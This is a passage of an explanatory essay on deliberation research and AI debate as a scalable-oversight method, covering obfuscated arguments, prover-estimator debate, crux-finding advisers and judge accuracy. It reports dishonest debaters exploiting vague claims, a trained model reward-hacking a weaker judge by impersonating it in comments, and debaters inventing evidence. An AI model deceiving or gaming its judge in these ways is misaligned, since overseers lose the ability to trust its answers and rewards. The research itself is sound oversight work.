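- **Normative** meta-consensus is agreement that the values in dispute are legitimate. The management would accept that patients have a reasonable claim to see a human, and the representative would accept that shorter waits matter.
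- **Epistemic** meta-consensus is agreement that the disputed beliefs are credible. The nurse and the management would each accept that an informed person could make the other's prediction.
- **Preference** meta-consensus is agreement about the nature of the choice, including which options are worth considering and how they relate to one another.

Normative and epistemic meta-consensus roughly match questions of value and fact. No type of meta-consensus matches questions of jurisdiction, although a group could also agree on which claims to the right to decide are reasonable. Dryzek and Niemeyer warn that the content of a meta-consensus matters, as does how people reached it. If management drew up the list of options, for instance, the group might agree on it only because nobody mentioned a better one.

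Preference meta-consensus is the easiest kind to measure because it can affect whether a vote has a clear winner. Suppose three members of the hospital's board rank three options: no tool, a tool with a doctor reviewing every decision to send someone home, and a tool used without that review.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Member A | None, reviewed, alone | None, reviewed, alone |
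| Member B | Reviewed, alone, none | Reviewed, alone, none |
| Member C | Alone, none, reviewed | Alone, reviewed, none |

Before the discussion, a majority prefers no tool to a reviewed tool, a majority prefers a reviewed tool to one working alone, and a majority prefers a tool working alone to no tool. Whatever the board picks, two of its three members would rather have something else. Member C is then persuaded that a reviewed tool is better than none. Each member's first choice is unchanged, but a majority now prefers the reviewed tool to each of the alternatives.

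The second set of rankings is single-peaked. This means the options can be arranged in a line, here from least to most automation, so that each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from that favourite. With an odd number of voters, single-peaked rankings always produce an option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. A group's proximity to single-peakedness is the share of its members in the largest subgroup whose rankings all fit one line. The board's proximity rose from two-thirds in the first set of rankings to 1 in the second.

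In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) looked for this change in Deliberative Polls, which survey a sample of citizens before and after they read briefing papers, talk in small groups and question experts. Participants' preferences came closer to being single-peaked, especially on issues that had attracted less attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Growing agreement about what to do did not fully explain the change.

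So discussion can organise a disagreement without ending it, even if nobody sorts the questions first. But one board member might order the options by risk to patients and another by cost, and their rankings would fit the same shared line even though they disagreed about what was at stake. An option such as "let the regulator decide" may not fit on the line. *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* (Ottonelli and Porello, 2012) discusses the theory that deliberation gives people a shared way of looking at the choice, but rankings alone can't confirm that it did.

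### Do people's choices follow from their reasons?

A newer measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, takes people's reasons into account. Participants rate how much they agree with statements about the values and beliefs involved in the issue, then rank the options. Researchers check whether each pair of participants agrees about the options to the same degree as about the statements.

Suppose the nurse's and the lawyer's ratings of the statements have a correlation of 0.6, and so do their rankings of the options. That pair is consistent. If the correlation between their rankings were −0.2 instead, they would share most of their reasons but want different things, so one of them may have overlooked something or may be judging by a reason that isn't on the list. Two people who disagree strongly about both the statements and the options are also consistent, so a group can score well without agreeing.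 *Deliberative reason index* therefore describes the result as a property of the group, not of any one member.

*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) applied the index to 19 deliberative forums and found that it rose in the vast majority of them. Group building, meaning time spent establishing how members would deliberate together, made the most difference and helped especially on complex issues. Without it, complexity was harder to overcome, and on complex issues, knowing that the forum would directly affect policy might even have made the reasoning worse.

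The researchers' survey separates reasons from options, but the forums were not required to sort their disagreements by type. The index combines values and beliefs, so a higher score can't show which of the two divides the members. Group building would be a demanding comparison for a sorting step, because it seems to help even when nobody asks what kind of question the group has.

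## How does AI debate narrow a dispute to a point a judge can check?

The planners of the science court wanted scientists as judges so that the judges could follow the experts' arguments. In an AI debate, the judge knows less than either side, so the debaters have to reduce their dispute to something the judge can check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for doing this, in which two AI systems take turns making short statements and the judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information.

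Suppose two AI systems debate where someone should go on holiday. The first answers Alaska and the second answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, it loses. The judge only has to decide whether the passport will arrive in time, without comparing the two places' beaches, prices and weather.

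The debate stays short because each reply attacks one part of the previous one. A full argument map of the holiday question would have many branches, but the debate follows only one. If both systems choose well where to attack, the result on that branch is evidence about the whole map. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a weak player can't evaluate two experts' moves but can count the score at the end. They also note that debating competitions penalise speakers for leaving any argument unanswered, whereas here a system can win by refuting a single claim that its opponent relied on.

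The proposal depends on the assumption that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues present this as something to test, and worry that people may side with whichever debater tells them what they already believe.

### Halving a disagreement

Suppose the hospital's management and an auditor add up the same 1,024 invoices in the same order and get different totals. The judge has time to do only one addition.

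Both sides started from zero, so they agree at the beginning and disagree at the end. The judge asks each for its running total after 512 invoices. If the two figures match, the totals must diverge somewhere in the second half. If they differ, the totals must diverge somewhere in the first half. The judge then asks for the total in the middle of that half, and so on. If the totals first diverge at invoice 700, the exchange goes like this:

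| Round | Running total after invoice | Do the two sides agree? | Invoices left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Yes | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 |

The two sides agree on the total after 699 invoices but disagree after 700, so the judge adds invoice 700 to the agreed total and sees who is wrong. The winner may have made a mistake somewhere else, but a side that has made no mistakes will always win. Doubling the number of invoices adds only one round, so about a million invoices would take 20 rounds.

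Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for checking a computer simulation. They also prove that debate can extend the range of questions a judge can settle using only quick checks. Such a judge normally needs someone to supply a short proof of the answer. With two debaters who have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, a much larger class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

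Computer scientists had studied similar arrangements long before AI debate. Li and colleagues trace the theory back to work by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer in 1981. They also cite *Refereed Delegation of Computation* (2013), in which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum studied how someone can hand a calculation to competing servers without trusting any of them.

Halving works for the invoices because both sides can state the halfway total, each addition has one right answer, and the judge can look at the invoice. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. Halving can also fail when the figures involve chance. Suppose the management simulates next year's emergency arrivals, with some randomness in each day's figure. A dishonest debater could choose a slightly low figure for every day. Checking one day would not reveal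 the trick, because each figure would be plausible on its own, but the total for the year would be implausibly low.

### When neither side can find the mistake

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates, mostly on physics problems, in which people played both the debaters and the judges. Dishonest debaters would make a vague statement early on and later claim whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, the researchers propose saving a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and letting the opponent question that copy later. The copy has no record of the debate after that point, so it can't choose the meaning that would help most. This deals with one cause of disputes over definitions, even if nobody recognises that the dispute is about a definition.

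Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a mistake that neither debater can find, even though both know the conclusion is wrong. Their simplest example uses a huge number called RSA-2048. An honest debater can show with a quick test that it is not prime. A dishonest debater insists that it is prime, splits its possible factors into a lower and an upper range, and claims that neither range contains a factor. At least one of those claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which without starting to find the factors. Nobody knows a fast way to do that for a number this large, so halving fails in the first round.

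A judge might learn to distrust that trick, because testing whether a number is prime is known to be much easier than finding its factors. The physics debates were more worrying. A dishonest debater could repeatedly pick a supporting claim that sounded relevant and had about an even chance of being true even if the debater's answer was wrong. After enough of these, some would be false, and together they could support almost anything. The honest arguments were also long. One example already had around 30 claims with less than half the argument written out, and the two sides' certainty about any final claim differed by at most about 4 percentage points (100% against 96%). The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

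Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks one step at random will find no error 999 times out of 1,000, so the check will rarely distinguish this argument from a sound one. Whether or not the argument is sound, one debater says it is fine and the other says it probably contains a mistake somewhere. The sceptics in the study of AI risk may have been in a similar position when they distrusted a long theoretical argument for catastrophe. Searching for the disputed step doesn't help someone whose objection is that the argument has too many steps.

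### Giving probabilities instead of finding the mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by giving the second debater an easier job. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. One AI system, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into smaller claims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true.
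3. The prover picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
4. They break that claim down in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.
5. The prover earns points for correctly identifying the estimator's errors, including inconsistencies between rounds. Larger errors earn more.

Suppose a dishonest prover makes 100 claims, one of which is false, and neither system can identify it. The estimator can win without finding the mistake by giving each claim a probability of 99%. Whichever claim the prover picks will probably be true, so the estimator will be wrong by only one percentage point and the prover will earn very little.

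But suppose an honest prover makes 100 true claims, and its argument depends on all of them. The estimator can again give each claim a 99% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, that implies only a 37% chance that the whole argument is sound, and the prover gains little by correcting any one estimate. The procedure can't distinguish this argument from the dishonest one, so it rejects both.

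The debate therefore works only if an honest prover can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that most of the papers in a field support some conclusion. The prover might say that 60 of 90 papers support it. If there is actually no majority, the prover must be wrong about at least 15 of the 60. A random check of one of those 60 then has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching an error, and ten such checks would catch one about 94% of the time. If the prover instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion, a single error could overturn the majority, and a random check might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it.

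Li and colleagues turn this into a simpler debate in which the second system either randomly picks a claim to examine, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, or objects that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Their guarantee holds for each question, rather than only on average like the earlier one. Both guarantees cover the same stable problems.

The theory is still changing. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of stability after some of them found an error in the main theorem. There is also little evidence that AI systems can learn to play the game as intended. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a prover and an estimator on reading comprehension questions, and report that the systems exploited weaknesses or stopped producing useful arguments. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's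 incentives and what training can teach. But their model had only a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so it may simply have lacked the ability.

Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, since one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that future debates might require computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use probabilities for claims that rest on noisy evidence. Someone would first have to sort the claims into these two kinds. This suggestion is a small version of the remedy claim, although stasis theory uses "questions of fact" broadly enough to cover both kinds.

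### What the judge lacked in the early experiments

Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. Two AI debaters saw the whole picture and argued for different digits by revealing one pixel at a time to an AI judge. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels, while the honest side won 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels. That figure fell to 74.4% if the dishonest debater didn't have to name a digit in advance. Making each side commit to a claim therefore helped the judge, but it only made clear what the two were claiming, not what kind of question divided them.

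Experiments with language were less encouraging at first. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people short arguments for competing answers to questions about long texts. The arguments did not make these readers, who lacked full access to the information, any more accurate.

In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters see a text that they hid from the judge. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a lone adviser addresses the judge. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, explain that many errors in consultancy arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent could quote that evidence. But Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, note that debate helped when skilled people debated but not when GPT-4 did.

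AI debaters soon improved. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had them argue about a science fiction story. According to Quanta Magazine, AI judges were right 76% of the time when the debaters had been trained to be persuasive, compared with 54% without a debate.

Part of debate's advantage over consultancy came from how the researchers set up the comparison. They usually made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge would be right only half the time by always believing the consultant. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, Michael says that the AI judge in one earlier experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time. The follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used a better-calibrated judge. More skilled debaters still led to more accurate judgements, but stronger consultants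 did not.

The judge in that study still saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. When a Google DeepMind team tested mathematics, coding and other tasks in 2024, debate beat consultancy by a smaller margin. Carro and colleagues point out that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone, although Quanta Magazine reported that debate always improved accuracy.

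The clearest early successes of AI debate came from showing the judge a passage the judge couldn't otherwise see. This narrows a dispute, but it is more like finding the right document than checking a chain of reasoning. Jiang and colleagues call the hidden text an artificial barrier, and instead have AI systems look together for the crux of their disagreement.

Carro and colleagues' own experiment is more encouraging. Human judges became more accurate even though the debaters' only advantage was being more capable than the judges, with no hidden text to draw on. Among the AI judges in one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance.

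### Can debate supply better rewards?

Developers often train an AI system by having another model judge its answers and rewarding the ones the judge approves. If the judge is weaker than the system, it will sometimes reward wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested whether debate would make the judge's verdicts more accurate.

A stronger model proposed and defended an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. In the debates, a critic then said whether it agreed and why, while consultancy had no critic. The judge could see the whole problem, and nobody had to defend an answer it didn't believe. The researchers used macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. They also reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done its own check of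 the answer instead of summarising what the others said.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked the answer: consultancy | Judge checked the answer: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
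| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though the first fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. In those three pairings, debate helped mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge verifies the critic's argument. This explanation is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it as a reliable rule.

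Almost all the gain came from the critic's first statement. Later rebuttals made no measurable difference, and in the three successful pairings judges reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. This fits poorly with the theory of debate, which expects step-by-step narrowing to help. The tasks may have been easy enough to check once the critic had pointed out the error. The study also measured only the accuracy of the rewards and did not train a model on them.

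In a study published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When rewarded by the judge alone, the model learned to exploit it. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's answers contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

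In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise its own solutions and received a higher reward when the judge rejected them. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for answers they knew to be correct. Its accuracy then held up for much longer. This matters more than the peak because in real use nobody would have the correct answers or know when to stop training.

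Kenton and colleagues also found evidence that more rounds can help. When they weakened the judge so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself, letting the solver reply to the critic brought accuracy nearly back to the stronger judge's level. So rebuttals may matter most when the judge has to rely on the debate.

But the critic sometimes pointed out steps that the solution had skipped instead of looking for the real mistake. At other times it quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones, which turned a dispute about a calculation into one about a definition. This seldom won a majority of the judge's votes. Without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every debate by writing at length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but also left less room to explain a subtle error.

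### What the last step has to be

The judge in that study had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the critic had found a flaw. A flawed solution can still reach the right answer, so the judge might have to solve the whole problem anyway. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this loses some of debate's theoretical benefit. In the invoice example, one check is enough because both sides agree on everything before invoice 700 and on how addition works.

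Zhang and colleagues write that a useful check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI system says. In their example, a reviewer picks one of a conference timetable's requirements at random, such as a speaker being free at a certain hour, and compares it with fixed records. If the timetable breaks at least one of 200 requirements, each check has at least a 1 in 200 chance of revealing it. The reviewer must also be able to carry out the check correctly, and a step that is trivial for a computer may be hard for a tired person. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge checking one inference on page 1,729 of a proof without knowing what most of its terms mean.

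In a debate over the nurse's objection, the two sides might narrow their disagreement to one patient whom the tool sent home, and the judge could check the hospital's records. But if the tool had instead told the patient to see a doctor the same day, the debate might end with the two sides disagreeing about what counts as a miss, a question of definition that the records can't settle.

The rules of debate don't require anyone to notice this. Debaters must keep attacking the weakest point, and in these experiments they were never asked to say what kind of point they had reached. A debate with the patients' representative might narrow in the same way, from waiting times to one patient and then to whether anyone should be sent home unseen. The judge would have no record to look up, as in any debate without a checkable answer, but would still have to name a winner.

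## Does searching for the crux help a weak judge?

In a standard debate, an AI system has to keep arguing even if it finds that its opponent is right. Jiang and colleagues tested an alternative called Disagreement Resolution, in which two AI advisers look for the crux together and either may change its answer. The idea comes from human mediation and double crux. Like debate, it is meant to leave a weak judge with only one disputed step to check.

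### How the advisers look for the crux

The procedure has five steps:

1. Two advisers answer a multiple-choice question separately and explain their reasoning. They continue only if their answers differ.
2. Each reads the other's reasoning and lists "every concrete conflict" between them, such as a different number or an unstated assumption. For each conflict, it says whether its own argument is stronger, the other's is, or neither.
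3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, for at most five turns.
5. A weaker model reads the result and gives the final answer. It may reject an answer that both advisers support.

One question was a puzzle about making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. The advisers had to pick the correct intermediate result from five numbers. GPT-4o chose 6, though its working was 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, which contains no 6 and leaves out a 7. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose 3/7, from (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24.

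GPT-4o and Claude swapped answers after reading each other's reasoning. On the second turn they swapped back, both reporting high confidence. On the third, Claude kept its answer of 3/7 and GPT-4o switched to it again, so they agreed. The judge, which had chosen 6 when answering alone, accepted 3/7.

The crux was whether GPT-4o's solution used all four numbers, which even a weak judge could check by counting. But Claude first pointed out the missing 7 on the third turn, just as GPT-4o was switching, so that can't have persuaded GPT-4o. The result also involved some luck, because if Claude had kept 6 on the second turn, the two would have agreed on the wrong answer and stopped. In an ordinary debate on the same puzzle, Claude pointed out the missing 7 in the fourth round, and the judge again chose 3/7.

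### What the judges gained

Jiang and colleagues used 620 questions from three expert-level benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam (more than 100 subjects). They kept only questions on which the two advisers disagreed on their own and one was right. One pair of advisers was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

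The table shows the judges' average accuracy. For comparison, the last row shows how often the better adviser in each pair was right at the start.

| Help for the judge | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent advisers | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
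| Better adviser alone, no judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

One of the two advisers was always right, so a judge who tossed a coin between them would have scored 50%, and debate did no better. Much of the improvement over the unaided score probably came from the advisers narrowing the options to two.

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of adviser pair, benchmark and judge. Its lead over two independent advisers was smaller and came entirely from the GLM and Kimi pair. With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, the judges did better when the two advised independently. The difference was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where the judges scored about 38% after the advisers' discussion and 57% with independent advice. Claude alone answered 64% of those questions correctly.

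Always trusting the better adviser would have worked slightly better than Disagreement Resolution overall. That strategy requires knowing which adviser is better, so Jiang and colleagues also dropped questions at random until each adviser was right about half the time. Across the 12 combinations, Disagreement Resolution then averaged about 59% and debate about 42%. Disagreement Resolution scored between 60% and 77% on GPQA and SuperGPQA, which is the best evidence that the discussion helped advisers find the truth. On Humanity's Last Exam it scored between 34% and 52%, no better than a coin toss.

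The benefit also depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, the researchers added GPT-4 as a stronger judge and ranked the three judges by their unaided scores. Disagreement Resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups. Stronger judges could apparently learn something from watching the advisers argue.

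### Why the judge hardly matters

An exchange can end in three ways. Both advisers may agree on the right answer, they may still disagree, or they may agree on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. Their formula for the judge's accuracy is, in simplified notation:

accuracy ≈ (1 − a) × T + (1 − b) × D × q

T is the probability that the advisers agree on the right answer, and D is the probability that they still disagree. When they disagree, q is the probability that the judge picks the right one of their two answers. The small corrections a and b account for cases where the judge rejects an agreed answer or picks an answer that neither adviser holds. Agreement traps don't appear in the formula because a judge who nearly always accepts an agreed answer will almost never get those questions right.

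With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the advisers agreed in 607 of the 619 completed exchanges, and the judge accepted 605 of those agreements. D was therefore about 0.02, so the judge's ability to choose between two answers could change overall accuracy by only about two percentage points. Jiang and colleagues consider this an advantage because the method works about equally well with a very weak judge, but it also means the judge hardly ever had a crux to assess.

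The reported scores imply that this judge was wrong 229 times. In at most 14 of those cases, the advisers still disagreed at the end or the judge rejected their agreement. In at least 215 cases, more than a third of all the agreements, the advisers must have agreed on a wrong answer that the judge then approved.

The advisers' confidence did little to show when they were wrong. Jiang and colleagues report that it was well calibrated when the advisers held the right answer, with Brier scores around 0.1, and much worse when they held a wrong one, with scores around 0.5. But the researchers counted "high" confidence as 75%, so a model that always reported high confidence would show a similar gap, scoring 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. Averaged over all their decisions, the four advisers scored between 0.24 and 0.27, about the same as the 0.25 a model would score by always saying 50%.

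The researchers prove that Disagreement Resolution beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the advisers are well calibrated. But the proof requires final Brier scores below about 0.06, which is far better than these averages.

### Was it the crux?

In Disagreement Resolution, unlike in debate, the advisers list their disagreements, share the goal of finding the right answer, may concede, and stop when they agree. Any of these differences might explain the higher scores.

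An ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a method to see what it contributed, could separate them. Jiang and colleagues did not test a version without the list of conflicts, though they varied how persuasive the advisers were and how eager they were to agree, and accuracy on GPQA stayed between 67% and 71%. They also did not ask the advisers for a crux in the stricter sense, which would have required saying which conflict would change their answer.

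Some advisers may have been easy to persuade. GPT-4o switched to the other adviser's answer in 86% of its decisions (50% to the right answer and 36% to the wrong one). Claude switched in 46% and Kimi in 35%.

Some of those changes might have happened without any discussion. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) describes a useful control, in which agents reconsider a question alone, after seeing the other agents' answers, or after seeing both their answers and their reasoning. The researchers examined 5,200 responses from five GPT-4o agents to questions on which the agents had initially disagreed. Only 3,277 (63%) were stable when the agent reconsidered alone. A similar control for Disagreement Resolution would show how much the other adviser's arguments contribute.

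Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and note that dishonest advisers would undermine both methods. This is a large assumption for scalable oversight, where the supervised system may be untrustworthy. A dishonest adviser could often get one as accommodating as GPT-4o to concede, and the judge would then see two experts in agreement.

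### Cooperating without having to agree

Advisers can also cooperate and still leave the decision to the judge. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, tested this with two models that look for errors in another model's answers. The two give separate verdicts and discuss a case only if the verdicts differ. Each defends its own verdict but is told to seek the truth, acknowledge the other's strongest point and propose two to four "decisive tests" that would settle the matter. Each then applies the tests to both sides. A decisive test is closer to a crux than an item on a list of conflicts, because failing it should change the verdict.

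The researchers compared this with competitive debate and with discussion aimed at consensus. The table shows average scores out of 100 over ten runs. The scoring rewards catching errors more than avoiding false alarms. The first model in each pair also served as the judge.

| Pair | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
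| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debaters often invented evidence or overstated their case, while consensus-seeking ones tended to repeat each other. Collaboration clearly beat competition, but it beat the better model working alone by at most about 2.6 points, and one pair did worse together than its better model did alone.

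Debating only when the first verdicts differed also improved competitive debate, which still scored below the collaborative version.

This study has the same gap as Jiang and colleagues' experiment. When the researchers removed quotation checking, confidence ratings and self-criticism, the average score in one comparison fell only from 86.2 to 85.6. They did not remove the decisive tests, so we don't know how much those tests contribute.

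The judges here were also as capable as one of the debaters. In a separate test, two copies of GPT-4o-mini argued before Mistral 7B, a weaker model. Collaboration scored 74.4 and competition 53.2, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.2. This was a hard test because two copies of one model have little new information to exchange, but accepting GPT-4o-mini's own answers would still have scored higher than using the weak judge.

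### What a judge loses when advisers agree

Disagreement can signal to a judge that an answer needs checking, but discussion can end the disagreement without anyone having found the truth. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports on panels of seven AI judges that were unanimous on only 25% of cases before discussion. After one round in which each judge saw the others' verdicts and short extracts of their reasoning, almost no disagreement was left. A safeguard that sends split decisions to a human would then send very few cases.

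The right side does not always win, either. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges a true or a false belief about a topic, showed them a debate and then had them deliberate in groups. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In similar groups that did not have to agree, judges in the minority with a true belief gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those with a false belief adopted the correct answer only 17.7% of the time.

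Groups of different models did better, with figures of 11.1% and 27.8% for groups of seven. This supports Jiang and colleagues' choice of two different models as advisers, although GPT-4o and Claude still fell into many agreement traps.

It might help to show the judge each adviser's first answer, and who changed sides and why. In the puzzle about 24, a judge who saw two experts swap answers twice would have had good reason to check the arithmetic.

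### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in Jiang and colleagues' experiment were all AI models. Human judges often start with a view of the question or of the AI system, and some evidence suggests that adversarial debate helps them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. They then questioned either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer only about half the time, and judged the claim again.

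| Participants | Debate: before and after | Single adviser: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups, though its advantage over a single adviser was not statistically significant among the sceptics. Debate was especially good at keeping participants from abandoning correct answers. Mainstream participants went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. An opponent who was free to concede might not have had this effect.

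AI judges that already hold an opinion respond less predictably to debate. When Carro and colleagues gave judges a false belief beforehand, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after the debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%.

People may also trust the AI system too much. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The participants could question a language model, which they knew was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone was right on 75% of the questions, so they would have done better by always accepting its answers.

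Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading them did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but these participants did better than the others when the model's own answer was wrong. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when those answers were wrong.

These results suggest a risk in using Disagreement Resolution with human judges. People who defer to one AI system would probably defer even more to two that agree, and they wouldn't see the opposing argument that might have helped them catch an error. The hospital's regulator would face this risk if two AI advisers first disagreed about the triage tool's safety and then presented a joint conclusion.

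### Nobody has tested sorting first

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have had AI systems establish what type of dispute they have before debating it. Chen and colleagues sorted their Reddit posts, but only to analyse how well models predict persuasion. Reber and colleagues had a model script a debate between two forecasters and extract their cruxes. But they told the model to drill down to "specific factual claims about the world", which treats the dispute as factual before the debate begins.

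Jiang and colleagues' questions all had a correct answer, so sorting them by type would have given them all the same label. Sorting the conflicts within each question might be more useful. When Claude wrongly switched to 6 in the puzzle, one conflict it listed was over the definition of a relevant intermediate result. It judged GPT-4o's argument to be better because 6 seemed a more natural step. But the question that mattered was a factual one, whether GPT-4o's solution used both 7s. An instruction to settle the factual conflicts first might have prevented the switch, although a single example can't show how often that would happen.

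The researchers have released their code, so others could test this with the same questions. In one version, the advisers could concede without listing any conflicts. In a second, they would also list the conflicts. In a third, they would identify which conflict would change each adviser's answer, and in a fourth, they would say what type of conflict it was. In a fifth, the judge would rule on the crux before either adviser could concede, so the judge would have something to decide.

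## What can AI debate do with questions of value and jurisdiction?

Anyone can check whether a puzzle's solution used both 7s, but no record shows whether the patients' representative is right that a hospital should not send a sick person home unseen. So researchers have to say what would make a decision about values better before they claim that debate improves such decisions.

### What would count as a correct verdict?

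*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) suggests that the correct verdict is the one a judge would give if someone pointed out all their biases, gave them all the knowledge in the world and let them think for as long as they liked. The judge would then be in what philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

Debate might help a judge answer a question of value better, because a debater can point out whatever the judge has overlooked, including the judge's own prejudices. Irving and Askell cite an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés. Otherwise identical résumés drew different response rates depending on whether the name sounded White or African American. If an AI debater argued against a candidate because of the name, its opponent could point this out, and at least some judges would probably discount the argument. A judge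 can see that the name should not affect the verdict without knowing who deserved the job. Irving and Askell proposed testing debate in this way but did not run the test.

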